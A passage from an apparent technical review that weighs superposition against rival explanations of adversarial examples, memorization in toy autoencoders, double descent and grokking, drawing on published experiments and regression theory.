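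Attacks designed not to transfer between networks fit superposition better. Nakkiran's method rewards an attack for leaving other networks' predictions unchanged. Since all the networks presumably respond to real features of the target class, this should remove the part of the attack that works through those features and leave whatever is specific to one network. Interference could well be specific to one network, because separate training runs can arrange the same features differently. But other accidents of training could be too, and nobody has checked whether these attacks follow the overlaps between features.

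Such attacks also occur without the special method. Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful attack changed the average prediction of four other networks, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. About 40% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when pixels could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that the attack changed real features of the data. On the superposition account, a high score could also come from interference, because networks with the same arrangement of features share the same interference.

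### Errors close to most inputs

A third group of explanations starts from geometry. In a space with many dimensions, a small region of errors can be close to almost all inputs. Suppose each input consists of 3,072 independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, which is about 4% of a typical input's length of 55. This holds regardless of the error region's shape or how the classifier works.

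Gilmer and colleagues gave experimental evidence for this kind of argument in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, and found errors close to most points even when the networks were almost always right. Real images are not distributed like this, so the numbers do not apply to them. The argument also doesn't explain where errors come from or why two networks would share them. Superposition could be one source of the errors. The two accounts conflict only if someone claims that removing superposition would make a network robust without lowering its error rate. The theorem rules that out for data of this kind once the attack is large enough.

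Other geometric accounts concern the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks that did not transfer were in sharp, narrow dips of the loss. They then used sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network toward weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At an attack size of 3/255, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average length of the change needed to alter features that the networks shared was 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. So there seem to be at least two weaknesses, and a training method can reduce one without affecting the other. A boundary's shape describes what a network does, and superposition might be part of the reason for that shape.

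### Six phenomena and their explanations

Gorton and Lewis list six facts about adversarial examples and say that superposition is enough to explain them all. The table shows what follows from the toy models and what is only compatible with superposition.

| Phenomenon | Explanation from superposition | Status | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | Attackers change features that overlap with the target | Derived in toy models | Added linear effects or geometry, equally good |
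| The changes look like noise | An attack changes many unrelated features | Compatible | Each pixel follows the sign of its gradient, equally good |
| Attacks transfer between networks | Networks share the same overlaps | Derived in toy models, if the data fix the arrangement | Networks learn the same non-robust features, equally good |
| Adversarial training is costly and lowers clean accuracy | Less superposition means less capacity | Compatible | Networks give up predictive but fragile features, at least as good |
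| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Neurons respond to single features | Compatible | Networks rely on features that people also use, equally good |
| Networks learn from mislabelled attacked images | Attacks contain useful features | Compatible | Attacks contain non-robust features of the target class, better |

The toy attacks change input features unrelated to the target, but the noise to be explained is a pattern of pixels. Deriving that noise from these attacks would require showing that small changes to many unrelated features look like noise in a photograph.

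Ilyas and colleagues also studied why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained five architectures on the mislabelled images made with one network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's attacks. This result would be expected if transfer depends on learning the same fragile features, but it does not exclude shared overlaps, which could affect both measurements.

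Limited capacity isn't needed to explain the loss of clean accuracy. In the two-input example, giving up x₂ lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84%, however many dimensions the network has. Adversarial training also takes more compute simply because every training step has to construct attacks first. The capacity explanation further assumes that robustness requires less superposition, but Bereska and colleagues found a larger number of effective features after adversarial training in some networks.

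Interpretability is where superposition makes the more specific prediction, that each neuron in a robust network should respond to fewer features. The rival explanation predicts only that people will recognize more of what the neurons respond to. Counting the features per neuron could distinguish the two explanations, but clearer-looking pictures of what neurons respond to could not.

### Casper's doubts about width and depth

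Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that adversarial examples mostly exploit useful features of the data. Casper cited the mislabelled-image result and work by Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) on a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. In that approximation, useful features that people cannot interpret emerge from the dataset and do not depend on any particular trained network. Casper considered the second finding weak evidence because real networks might not use those features.

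Casper was unconvinced by the 2022 toy experiment because it shows only a correlation. A network that learns more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to exploit. The later classification experiments partly address this objection, since the number of classes alone could not explain the drop in robustness. Casper also objected that the measure of features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights, but accepted a commenter's reply that this scale is meaningful in the toy autoencoder.

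Casper's most important objection was about network shape. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of parameters. According to Casper, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found the exact opposite in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*.

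Davies questioned the prediction in *All of Xander Davies's Comments + Replies*. Davies expected two networks that learn the same features with the same number of neurons to have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape, and also asked how non-robust features would explain the finding. Casper answered that the prediction depends on whether superposition describes a whole network or a single layer. A thin layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one to represent the same amount of information about an input.

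Casper and Davies make different assumptions about which features each layer must represent. Suppose five layers of 20 neurons replace one layer of 100. If every layer must represent the same 50 features, features per dimension rise from 0.5 to 2.5, as Casper expects. If each layer represents a different ten, the ratio stays at 0.5, as Davies expects. The networks are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to the outputs of earlier blocks. Earlier features therefore tend to stay in the same space as later ones, which somewhat favours Casper's assumption.

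The finding is a weaker test than Casper's summary suggests. Huang and colleagues described each network by its depth share, which is the total number of blocks divided by that number plus the sum of the widening factors (multipliers that set how wide each stage is). They held computation fixed, but not the number of parameters or the clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rose until the depth share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly, so the narrowest networks were not the most robust. The widely used WRN-28-10 has a depth share of about 0.29. When they varied depth or width alone, they found no substantial correlation with robustness.

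All of these networks had also gone through adversarial training. The results therefore show which shapes benefit most from that training, while the superposition hypothesis is mainly about why networks are vulnerable without it. A direct test would compare networks of different shapes that had ordinary training and equal clean accuracy, and would measure superposition in each layer.

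## Small datasets in the toy model: stored examples and a bump in test loss

In the 2022 experiments, the toy autoencoder received new random inputs throughout training, so it had no fixed examples to memorize. In January 2023, Henighan and colleagues studied memorization by training the same network on finite datasets of different sizes. The network stored the examples themselves in superposition when the dataset was small, and it stored features when the dataset was large. At sizes in between, its error on new inputs rose.

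### Training on a fixed dataset

Each input had 10,000 equally important features with a sparsity of S = 0.999, so about ten were active at a time. Henighan and colleagues scaled every input to length 1, which makes memorization easier. They mostly used m = 2 hidden dimensions so that they could plot the hidden vectors. Each network trained for 50,000 steps, using its whole dataset at every step, with a weight decay of 0.01. Training in two dimensions often gets stuck, so they sometimes tried several random starts and kept the network with the lowest training loss.

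These settings make the examples nearly orthogonal. A given feature is active in both examples of a pair with probability 0.001², so a pair shares 10,000 × 0.001² = 0.01 features on average. About 99% of pairs share no features, so their inner product is zero. Pairs that share one feature have an average inner product of about 0.08.

A set of T orthogonal examples fits two descriptions equally well. It could come from 10,000 features that occur in random combinations, or from T features that each occur in a single example. When T is much smaller than 10,000, the description with T features is simpler.

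### From polygons to a pentagon

With few training examples, the feature directions (the columns of W) are scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of those examples, h = Wx, form a regular polygon with one corner for each of the T examples.

Henighan and colleagues tracked this change by applying the dimensionality formula to the hidden vectors:

Dᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σ(ĥᵢ·hⱼ)², summing over all T examples

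where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1. In a regular polygon of radius r, the angles between hᵢ and the T vectors are the multiples of 2π/T. The sum is therefore r² times the sum of cos²(2πj/T) for j from 0 to T − 1. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2 and the cosines of 2θ cancel around the circle, the squared cosines add up to T/2 for any T of at least 3. This gives

Dᵢ = r² / (r²T/2) = 2/T

The small-data networks followed this formula. But a polygon of any radius satisfies it, so the match shows how a network arranges its examples but not how accurately it reconstructs them.

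With about 5,000 or more training examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network mostly ignored the other 9,995. The five had a dimensionality clearly below the expected 2/5, which Henighan and colleagues attribute to the many ignored features, whose small contributions add up in the denominator of the dimensionality formula. About 99.5% of inputs contain none of the five features, so such a network reconstructs almost nothing of a typical input.

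Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the examples nor the features formed a clear shape, and both had low dimensionality.

### How a polygon can store examples

It may seem surprising that a plane can hold dozens of examples when it holds only five features. A calculation for examples that share no features shows how. Suppose that feature f occurs only in example j, with strength s. Let its direction be

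w_f = s hⱼ

The squared strengths in each example add up to 1, so W sends example j exactly to hⱼ. When the network receives example i instead, the raw reading of feature f is s(hⱼ·hᵢ). With a bias of −sc, the output is

ReLU(s(hⱼ·hᵢ − c))

This should equal s when i = j, which requires ‖h‖² − c = 1. It should be zero for every other example. The hardest cases are the two neighbours on the polygon, for which ‖h‖²cos(2π/T) must be no larger than c. Together, the two requirements give

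‖h‖²(1 − cos(2π/T)) ≥ 1

For five examples, the smallest squared length is 1.45 and c is 0.45. The same values removed the interference in the pentagon of features. For larger T, the length must grow roughly as T/4.4. The table lists the smallest lengths that work and the bias required for the strongest feature in a typical example. That feature has a strength of about 0.5 after scaling.

| Examples stored (T) | Length of each hidden vector | Bias on the strongest feature |
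|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| 30 | 6.8 | −22 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −250 |
| 1,000 | 225 | −25,000 |

Henighan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited numerical precision, the network can store any number of such examples. Features are harder to pack this tightly because their strengths vary, and a large negative bias would remove the weak ones. A stored example always has the same strength, so the network can set the bias to match it exactly.

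The limit on features also depends on the loss. Roe and Goldstein (2025), in *Alternative models of superposition*, trained a linear version with 100 features in two dimensions and counted only the error on one target feature, ignoring false readings of all the others. Given one feature at a time, the network ranked the right one highest for 31 of the 100. A network trained without other features in the background could do so for more than 50. The usual loss penalizes false readings, which makes it too high for training to settle on such crowded arrangements.

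More hidden dimensions also make memorization easier. The angle between neighbouring points on a sphere in m dimensions shrinks as T^(−1/(m−1)), so the required length grows only as T^(1/(m−1)), which is the cube root of T in four dimensions.

### How large the weights can grow

In the trained networks, the lengths of the hidden vectors peaked at about T = 30 examples, fell rapidly in the middle regime and then levelled off. The norms of W and b followed the same trend.

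The training schedule may explain the peak. Henighan and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that normally changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and gradually fell to zero, so a parameter could move by about 25 over the whole run. The exact polygon for 30 examples needs biases of about −22, and the one for 40 needs about −40. With more than 30 examples, these networks could probably store their data only approximately, even when they still arranged it in a polygon.

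A weight decay of 0.01 was a weaker limit. Over a full run, it would shrink a weight that received no other updates by about 22%. With a weight decay of 1.0, a parameter of size 1 shrinks in each step by as much as the optimizer can normally add, so parameters cannot grow much beyond 1. In the polygon calculation, this limits exact storage to about seven examples.

Henighan and colleagues varied weight decay and training length in networks with m = 4, which are easier to train. The bump in test loss grew with lower weight decay and with longer training, and it disappeared when weight decay was raised to 1.0. These results fit the idea that the bump depends on large weights, although the polygon calculation is for two dimensions and perfectly orthogonal examples.

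### The bump in test loss

For each dataset size, Henighan and colleagues trained networks on four different random datasets and averaged their test losses. The average loss had a clear peak between the dataset sizes at which networks stored examples and those at which they stored features. As dataset size increased toward this peak, the networks did worse on new inputs.

In two dimensions, the test loss peaked at only about 1.01. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1, because every input has length 1 and the loss adds up the squared errors of all the features. The five features of the pentagon account for 5/10,000 of an input's squared length on average, so reconstructing them perfectly would lower the loss to just 0.9995. The curve also has no real first descent, because a network that has stored a few examples should output almost nothing for a new input, so its test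 loss starts close to 1.

The polygon calculation suggests why the loss then rises. With 30 stored examples, the network responds only if the input's hidden vector reaches about 98% of the way to a stored one. New inputs share few features with the stored examples, so their hidden vectors are much shorter. On average, they are about √(T/10,000) times as long as a stored example's, which is about 5% for 30 examples and 70% for 5,000. With 5,000 examples, many new inputs would therefore trigger stored examples they happen to overlap with, and the network would output features the inputs don't have. Large weights make these errors worse because the readings grow with the square of the vectors' length.

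Henighan and colleagues concluded that overfitting in their networks consists of storing data points in superposition, and that double descent occurs as the networks switch to storing features. They also mapped the test loss over both T and m, again averaging four networks for each combination. In some regions more data increased the loss, and in others a larger network did, so the bump is not limited to two dimensions.

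### Compression in place of label noise

Double descent is often strongest when some training labels are wrong. In the toy model, the correct output is the input itself, so the data have no such errors. Henighan and colleagues argue that compression acts as noise instead. Two neurons cannot represent 10,000 features without some reconstruction error, however well the model is trained.

Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, found double descent in other nonlinear autoencoders and identified noise in the training data as a key factor. Anomalous training examples could also cause double descent, and it appeared in gene-activity data when the training and test data came from different laboratory conditions. When they trained on partly noisy synthetic data and tested on clean data, the test loss had no second peak if at most 20% of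 the training examples were noisy or if the noise was only as strong as the signal.

This is consistent with the compression argument. The clean synthetic data of Rahimi and colleagues lay in a low-dimensional subspace, so a wide enough bottleneck could transmit it without loss. The toy model's data has 10,000 independent features, too many for its bottleneck to transmit without loss. A direct test would use noise-free data and vary how much of it the bottleneck can represent.

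Rahimi and colleagues also proved that linear autoencoders show no double descent as they grow. Their proof assumes the training examples span all input dimensions, so it does not apply to the smallest datasets. The finding still fits the toy results in one respect, because the toy autoencoder needs its ReLU to separate neighbouring examples on a polygon.

### Two replications

Henighan and colleagues invited other researchers to test the results and published their comments with the paper. Adam Jermyn, then an independent AI safety researcher, repeated the experiment with m = 2 and found the same three regimes, though the numbers differed considerably.

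| | Henighan and colleagues | Jermyn |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the middle regime | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Start of the regime of stored features | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss in the middle regime | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Jermyn's biases also had a peak norm about three times larger. This alone does not explain the difference in test loss, because tripling the errors would raise the squared error only ninefold. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed but could not identify it. This did not concern them much, because they cared about whether the transition exists, not where it occurs. That is reasonable for the transition, but the height of the bump remains uncertain. A network with a loss of 1.01 does slightly worse than one that outputs only zeros, while one with a loss of 5,000 produces very large false outputs.

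In Jermyn's replication, the norm of the biases was smaller than that of the weights for very small datasets and larger for somewhat bigger ones, which matches the polygon calculation well. In that calculation, the norm of W is √T‖h‖ and the norm of b is √T(‖h‖² − 1), so the norm of b becomes larger when ‖h‖ passes 1.62, at about seven examples.

Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features and S = 0.99. Each input still has about ten active features, but two examples share 0.1 features on average, ten times as many as before. Double descent still occurred, with similar arrangements of features and examples. Hobbhahn also found it with other loss functions and with an additional ReLU between the two layers. According to his follow-up post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, the transition came at a tenth of the original experiment's dataset size.

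### What sets the size of the transition

Jermyn tested two explanations that Henighan and colleagues had proposed for when a network starts to learn features. The first is that it does so when it can no longer store the examples, for instance because weight decay limits its weights. If so, stronger weight decay should make the transition happen with fewer examples. The second is that the network has to see each feature several times, in different combinations, to tell the features apart. If so, the transition should occur at a fixed value of T(1 − S), the average number of times each feature appears.

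Changing the sparsity moved the transition, but changing the weight decay did not. Networks trained at very different sparsities all began to learn features when each feature had appeared about ten times. So weight decay affects the height of the bump, as the experiments with m = 4 showed, but apparently not the point where the network switches to learning features.

Ten appearances is a rough figure. The switch came at five appearances in Henighan and colleagues' main experiments and at 20 in Jermyn's. The curves for different sparsities also lined up less well in networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn thought other factors might be involved.

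### Repeated examples

Real datasets often contain copies of the same example. Jermyn studied their effect in datasets large enough for the network to learn features. Two or three copies of an example made no visible difference. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times replaced one of the five features in the pentagon, so datapoint features and generalizing features can share the same two dimensions. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

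Jermyn compared the benefits of storing an example and storing a feature. If an example appears R times among T, storing it perfectly lowers the average training loss by about R/T. One of n equally common features accounts for 1/n of the loss on average. The example is therefore worth storing when

R > T/n

up to a constant factor. This threshold does not depend on sparsity. Jermyn's networks roughly followed it when T/n was large, with a constant of about 0.4. When T/n was small, they needed more copies than the formula predicts.

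For examples that appear only once, the same comparison favours storing examples as long as T is less than n. This could also explain where the transition occurs, but in the standard setup it is hard to distinguish from an explanation based on how often each feature appears. With 10,000 features and S = 0.999, a dataset of 10,000 examples has as many examples as features, and each feature appears ten times. Hobbhahn's version changed n and S together, so both explanations predict the tenfold shift. Jermyn's comparison across sparsities can distinguish them only if n stayed fixed.

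### The middle regime and failed optimization

The shapeless middle regime worried the researchers because they could not tell whether it still consisted of linear features in superposition. Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan returned to it in July 2023 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results. They trained networks with many learning rates and found that the middle regime was partly an artefact of poor optimization. Hidden vectors have little room to move past one another in two dimensions, and even with few examples, training sometimes left them on two circles of different radii instead of one.

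With better optimization, memorizing examples gave the lowest training loss for datasets of up to about 500,000 examples. Beyond that, storing features gave a lower loss. The switch was abrupt, and the slope of the minimum training loss jumped at that point. Anthropic compares this to a first-order phase transition, such as water freezing.

Such a late switch is plausible given how much each solution lowers the loss. Reading five features perfectly lowers the average loss by 5/10,000. To match that in a dataset of 500,000, the network has to store 250 examples. Arranging them as the corners of a polygon requires hidden vectors about 56 units long, which is possible in principle but far longer than the original training schedule could produce.

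Between about 5,000 and 500,000 examples, the networks in the original experiment learned features even though a memorizing solution had a lower training loss. The transition that Henighan and colleagues saw therefore depends on which solution training can find, and with a better optimizer the networks would have kept memorizing on much larger datasets. Jermyn had already seen signs of this in some runs with 10,000 examples, where the network briefly learned generalizing features and then lost them before the end of training.

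As the dataset grew beyond about 1,000 examples, the memorizing network increasingly stored clusters of examples with shared features instead of single examples. Anthropic explains that the examples in smaller datasets are mutually orthogonal with high probability, but this is only approximately true in the original setup. With 13 examples, it is already more likely than not that two of them share a feature, and with 1,000, each example shares a feature with about ten others. The network seems to start forming clusters only once the examples overlap about this much.

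A direction for a cluster represents something several training examples share, but it may be useless for new inputs. It is neither a pure datapoint feature nor one of the 10,000 true features. Anthropic does not expect optimization failures to be nearly as common in more realistic networks, which have many more dimensions. If that is right, such clusters may be a better model of memorization in large networks than the single-example polygons.

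### Which results need orthogonal examples

Henighan and colleagues chose their task to produce the most extreme version of the effect. They found that networks most clearly treat single examples as features when the examples are orthogonal and have similar lengths. The regular polygon and the ability to store any number of examples exactly both rely on these conditions. Separate weights for the encoder and decoder would remove the need for equal lengths and would be closer to most real networks. However, the hidden vectors would then generally differ in length and no longer form a regular polygon.

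The switch from examples to features and the bump in test loss depend less on these conditions. Both still appeared when Hobbhahn increased the overlap between examples tenfold, changed the loss or changed the architecture. They also occur in wider networks. But the inputs in all these experiments were random combinations of independent features, and natural images and texts are much more strongly correlated.

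A network can store examples without superposition. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied a denoising autoencoder with a ReLU hidden layer. It learns to recover clean inputs from noisy ones and is a simple model of an image generator. If the training examples are well separated and there are at least as many hidden neurons as examples, the loss has a local minimum in which each example has its own neuron, whose weights are a scaled copy of that example. With many examples per neuron, the loss has a local minimum in which the weights instead represent the main patterns within each cluster of data.

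They confirmed this with photographs of faces. When the network was trained on five photographs, its weights looked like the photographs, but with 10,000 they captured general patterns. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can memorize duplicated examples while learning general patterns from the rest, much as in Jermyn's experiment. So the change from storing examples to storing shared structure can occur without superposition. In the toy autoencoder, the examples overlap because the hidden layer has only two dimensions.

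In larger image generators, Zhang and colleagues found that memorized images produced unusually strong activity in a few neurons. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranking images by the spread of their activations alone placed a memorized image above a newly generated one 98.7% of the time. This looks more like storage in dedicated neurons than storage spread over many, although several memorized images could share the same few neurons.

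### Looking for memorized digits

Researchers usually don't know the true features of a real network, but they do know its training examples. Olah used this in a small classifier with 512 hidden neurons, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Since a memorized digit probably also activates some general features, Olah looked for the direction v in which each example stands out most:

Dᵢ* = max over v of (v·hᵢ)² / Σ(v·hⱼ)²

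Most digits had similar values of this maximal data dimensionality, but a few, mostly strange-looking ones, had values almost 100 times higher. Olah was tempted to conclude that the network had memorized these digits, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Hobbhahn reproduced the overall pattern but found several reasons for caution. The values and the ranking of the digits hardly changed between random initialization and the end of training. Weight decay had almost no effect. Digits that the network misclassified in training were spread evenly over the range of values, although one would expect them to have low values if the network had failed to learn them.

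These results are less puzzling once one solves the maximization, which gives

Dᵢ* = hᵢᵀ(Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ

when the activations span all the hidden dimensions. Statisticians know this quantity as leverage. It measures how far an observation lies from the bulk of the data, and it never exceeds 1. An odd-looking digit is likely to have unusual activations even in a network with random weights, so a high value does not show that the network memorized it.

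The leverages also add up to the number of dimensions that the activations span. In the toy autoencoder with m = 2, their average is therefore 2/T whether the network stores examples or features. Hobbhahn found higher values for smaller datasets, but this follows from the formula. Only the distribution of leverages over the examples could reveal memorization. A more informative test would be to train one network with a given digit and another without it, and compare the digit's leverage in the two.

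## Other explanations of double descent

Double descent also occurs in models that cannot have superposition. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019) and found it in random forests, which average many decision trees and have no activation space. They also found it in two-layer networks and in linear models built on random features of the input. Superposition is therefore not necessary for double descent, but it could still cause the bump in the toy autoencoder.

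### A model that can only just fit its data

The simplest case is linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of P inputs and is trained to minimize the squared error on T examples. If T is less than P, many sets of weights fit every example exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. The interpolation threshold is the point T = P, where the model has just enough weights for an exact fit.

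A model with two weights shows what goes wrong there. Suppose the correct output is the sum of the two inputs, so both weights should be 1, and one training label is too high by 0.1.

| Training examples | Fitted weights | Prediction for (0, 1), which should be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.02), labelled 1.12 instead of 1.02 | 1.12 and 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus (1, 0) labelled 1 | 1 and 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus (0.5, 1) labelled 1.5 | 1.05 and 0.98 | 0.98 |

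With two examples, the model can estimate the second weight only from a difference of 0.02 in the second input. To fit the wrong label, it has to raise that weight by 0.1/0.02 = 5. With one example, it leaves the second weight close to zero, which is a smaller error. The third example corrects the weight.

*Double Descent Demystified* (2023), by Schaeffer and colleagues, extends this to any number of inputs. Let e be the list of residual errors, the parts of the training labels that even the best possible weights would get wrong. For a test input x, these residuals change the prediction by

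Σ (1/sᵣ)(x·vᵣ)(uᵣ·e), summing over directions r

Here vᵣ is a direction in the input space, sᵣ measures how much the training inputs vary along it, and uᵣ describes how that variation is distributed over the examples. A term is large if the training inputs barely vary along vᵣ, the residuals line up with that variation, and the test input has a large component along vᵣ. The smallest sᵣ tends to be lowest near T = P, because by then the earlier examples cover almost every direction and a new example is unlikely to point far along the remaining one.

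Schaeffer and colleagues removed each of the three conditions in turn, for example by discarding the directions with small sᵣ. The peak disappeared every time, in synthetic data and in three real datasets on house prices, diabetes and life expectancy.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the exact size of the peak for independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the fitted weights add an average squared error, called the variance, of

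σ²P/(T − P − 1) if T > P + 1

σ²T/(P − T − 1) if P > T + 1

Between these ranges it is infinite. When T is less than P, the error also includes a bias of ‖β‖²(1 − T/P), because T examples reveal only T of the P directions. Here β is the list of true weights. The table gives the result for P = 100, σ² = 0.04 and ‖β‖² = 1. The total includes the noise in the test labels.

| Training examples (T) | Bias | Variance | Total test error |
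|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 3.92 | 3.98 |
| 110 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Increasing the number of examples from 80 to 98 makes the test error almost ten times larger, even though each input has its own weight and nothing overlaps.

The same mechanism produces a peak in test error as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted random-feature models to 10,000 handwritten digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was useless as a classifier, and then fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked there. With more features, the model could fit the digits with smaller weights, which gave a smoother function.

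Overfitting also depends on training time. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the course of gradient descent for linear models. A direction with sᵣ² = 0.01 takes 100 times as long to learn as one with sᵣ² = 1, and eventually contributes 100 times as much error from noise, so stopping early avoids most of this error. Directions in which the data do not vary are never learned and add no such error, which protects models with many more parameters than examples. In simulations, nonlinear networks also overfitted most when their size matched the dataset's.

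A penalty on the squared weights works similarly. With a penalty of strength ρ, the factor 1/sᵣ becomes sᵣ/(sᵣ² + ρ), which cannot exceed 1/(2√ρ). According to *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), double descent disappears when the penalty is optimal.

### Residual errors without noise

Henighan and colleagues argued that compression takes the place of noise in the toy autoencoder, and the regression theory supports this. In the theorem of Belkin, Hsu and Xu, features that the model leaves out act exactly like noise, and their squared weights add to the noise variance σ². If noiseless labels depend equally on 200 inputs, with ‖β‖² = 1, and the model uses only 100 of them, the other 100 act like noise of variance 0.5. With 98 examples, the model's variance is then 49. Schaeffer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the toy autoencoder, where the residual errors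 are deterministic.

*eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024) describes how features omitted from a model cause errors. On a limited sample, an omitted feature can look like a combination of the features in the model, so fitting the model assigns the omitted feature's effect to those features. This is called aliasing. It resembles interference, but it comes from overlap between the features' values in the training sample rather than between their directions in a hidden layer. Aliasing can occur even if every feature in the model has its own dimension.

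A later version of *Double Descent Demystified* also disputes the contrast between datapoint features and generalizing features. The formula for the fitted weights uses the inner products between training examples when T is less than P, and those between input variables when T is greater than P. The paper compares the first set to datapoint features and the second to generalizing features. The two sets have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and a model with T less than P can generalize well. In the table above, the test error is 1.04 with no training data and 0.41 with 80 examples.

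This is a fair objection to equating datapoint features with overfitting. But in regression, the two formulas both express the same smallest-norm solution, and no new kind of representation appears at T = P. The analogy with regression therefore does not explain why the hidden vectors in the toy autoencoder change from a polygon of examples to a pentagon of features.

The later version derives adversarial examples from the same sum. An attacker can move a test input along the direction with the smallest sᵣ, where the weights are least reliable. In the two-weight model trained on two examples, raising the second input by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.6 instead of 0.1. Linear regression therefore connects adversarial vulnerability with double descent without superposition. Finding the two together in a network is thus weak evidence that superposition causes both.

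### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for double descent in standard networks. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers on text translation. In some runs, they gave a fixed share of the training images random wrong labels.

Test error peaked when the network was just large enough to reach zero training error. Wrong labels, additional images, and random crops and flips all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They proposed that test error behaves strangely when this number is close to T, the number of training examples. The hypothesis is informal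 because they could not specify how close.

Longer training increases effective complexity, so a single large network can pass through the peak as it trains. The test error of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels fell, rose and fell again. Adding training data can also put a model that was past the peak back at it. Some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

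Wrong labels made the peaks higher, but some peaks appeared without them. With the original labels, ResNet-18 had a peak on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10, and the translation models also had peaks. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the peaks to a mismatch between the data and what the networks can represent. They point out that labels from a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect as random labels. This mismatch corresponds to residual errors in regression.

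Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, studied the representations that networks learn and concluded that double descent arises in imperfect models trained on noisy data. They argue that large networks fit the noisy examples but keep them separate from the information in the clean examples around them. This doesn't easily explain the peaks that Nakkiran and colleagues found without added noise, unless the original labels contained enough mistakes.

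Regularization had much the same effect as in regression. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the weight decay of a ResNet-18 and got a curve like the one for network size. Stopping training at the best moment removed most peaks, though not the one for ResNets on CIFAR-100 with the original labels. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find double descent.

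A vote among five networks helped most near the peak. This also fits the regression account, because voting reduces errors that vary from one network to another. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s had a clear peak in their error on attacked images, even without wrong labels. None of these experiments measured superposition.

### Competition between memorizing and generalizing

Double descent can also arise when a model learns different features at different rates. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that in linear regression, features of different scales each have their own U-shaped error curve as regularization varies. If the low points of these curves are far enough apart, their sum has two dips.

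Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, apply a similar idea to networks. They assume that a network first learns quick rules that generalize fairly well, then memorizes, and finally learns slower patterns that generalize well and that training ultimately favours. As a result, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. If the quick rules are weak, the same sequence produces grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but stays near chance on new data for a long time before suddenly improving.

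They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97. Test loss fell, rose and fell again both as training continued and as the networks became wider. They also identified one of the quick rules, that zero divided by anything is zero. But their mathematical model has four adjustable parameters for each of three patterns, so it's not surprising that it can reproduce both curves.

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes predictions that are easier to test. It builds on a proposal by Varma and colleagues (2023) that a network's memorizing and generalizing circuits, the parts that carry out each computation, compete during training. Training favours the circuit that achieves a low loss with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of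 examples, so training favours the general rule above some critical dataset size.

Huang and colleagues measured both sides of this competition in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the same task as in the network that adds numbers with waves. Wider networks could memorize more random answers and also needed fewer examples to learn the general rule. A network with hidden width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, but one with width 32 needed 4,000.

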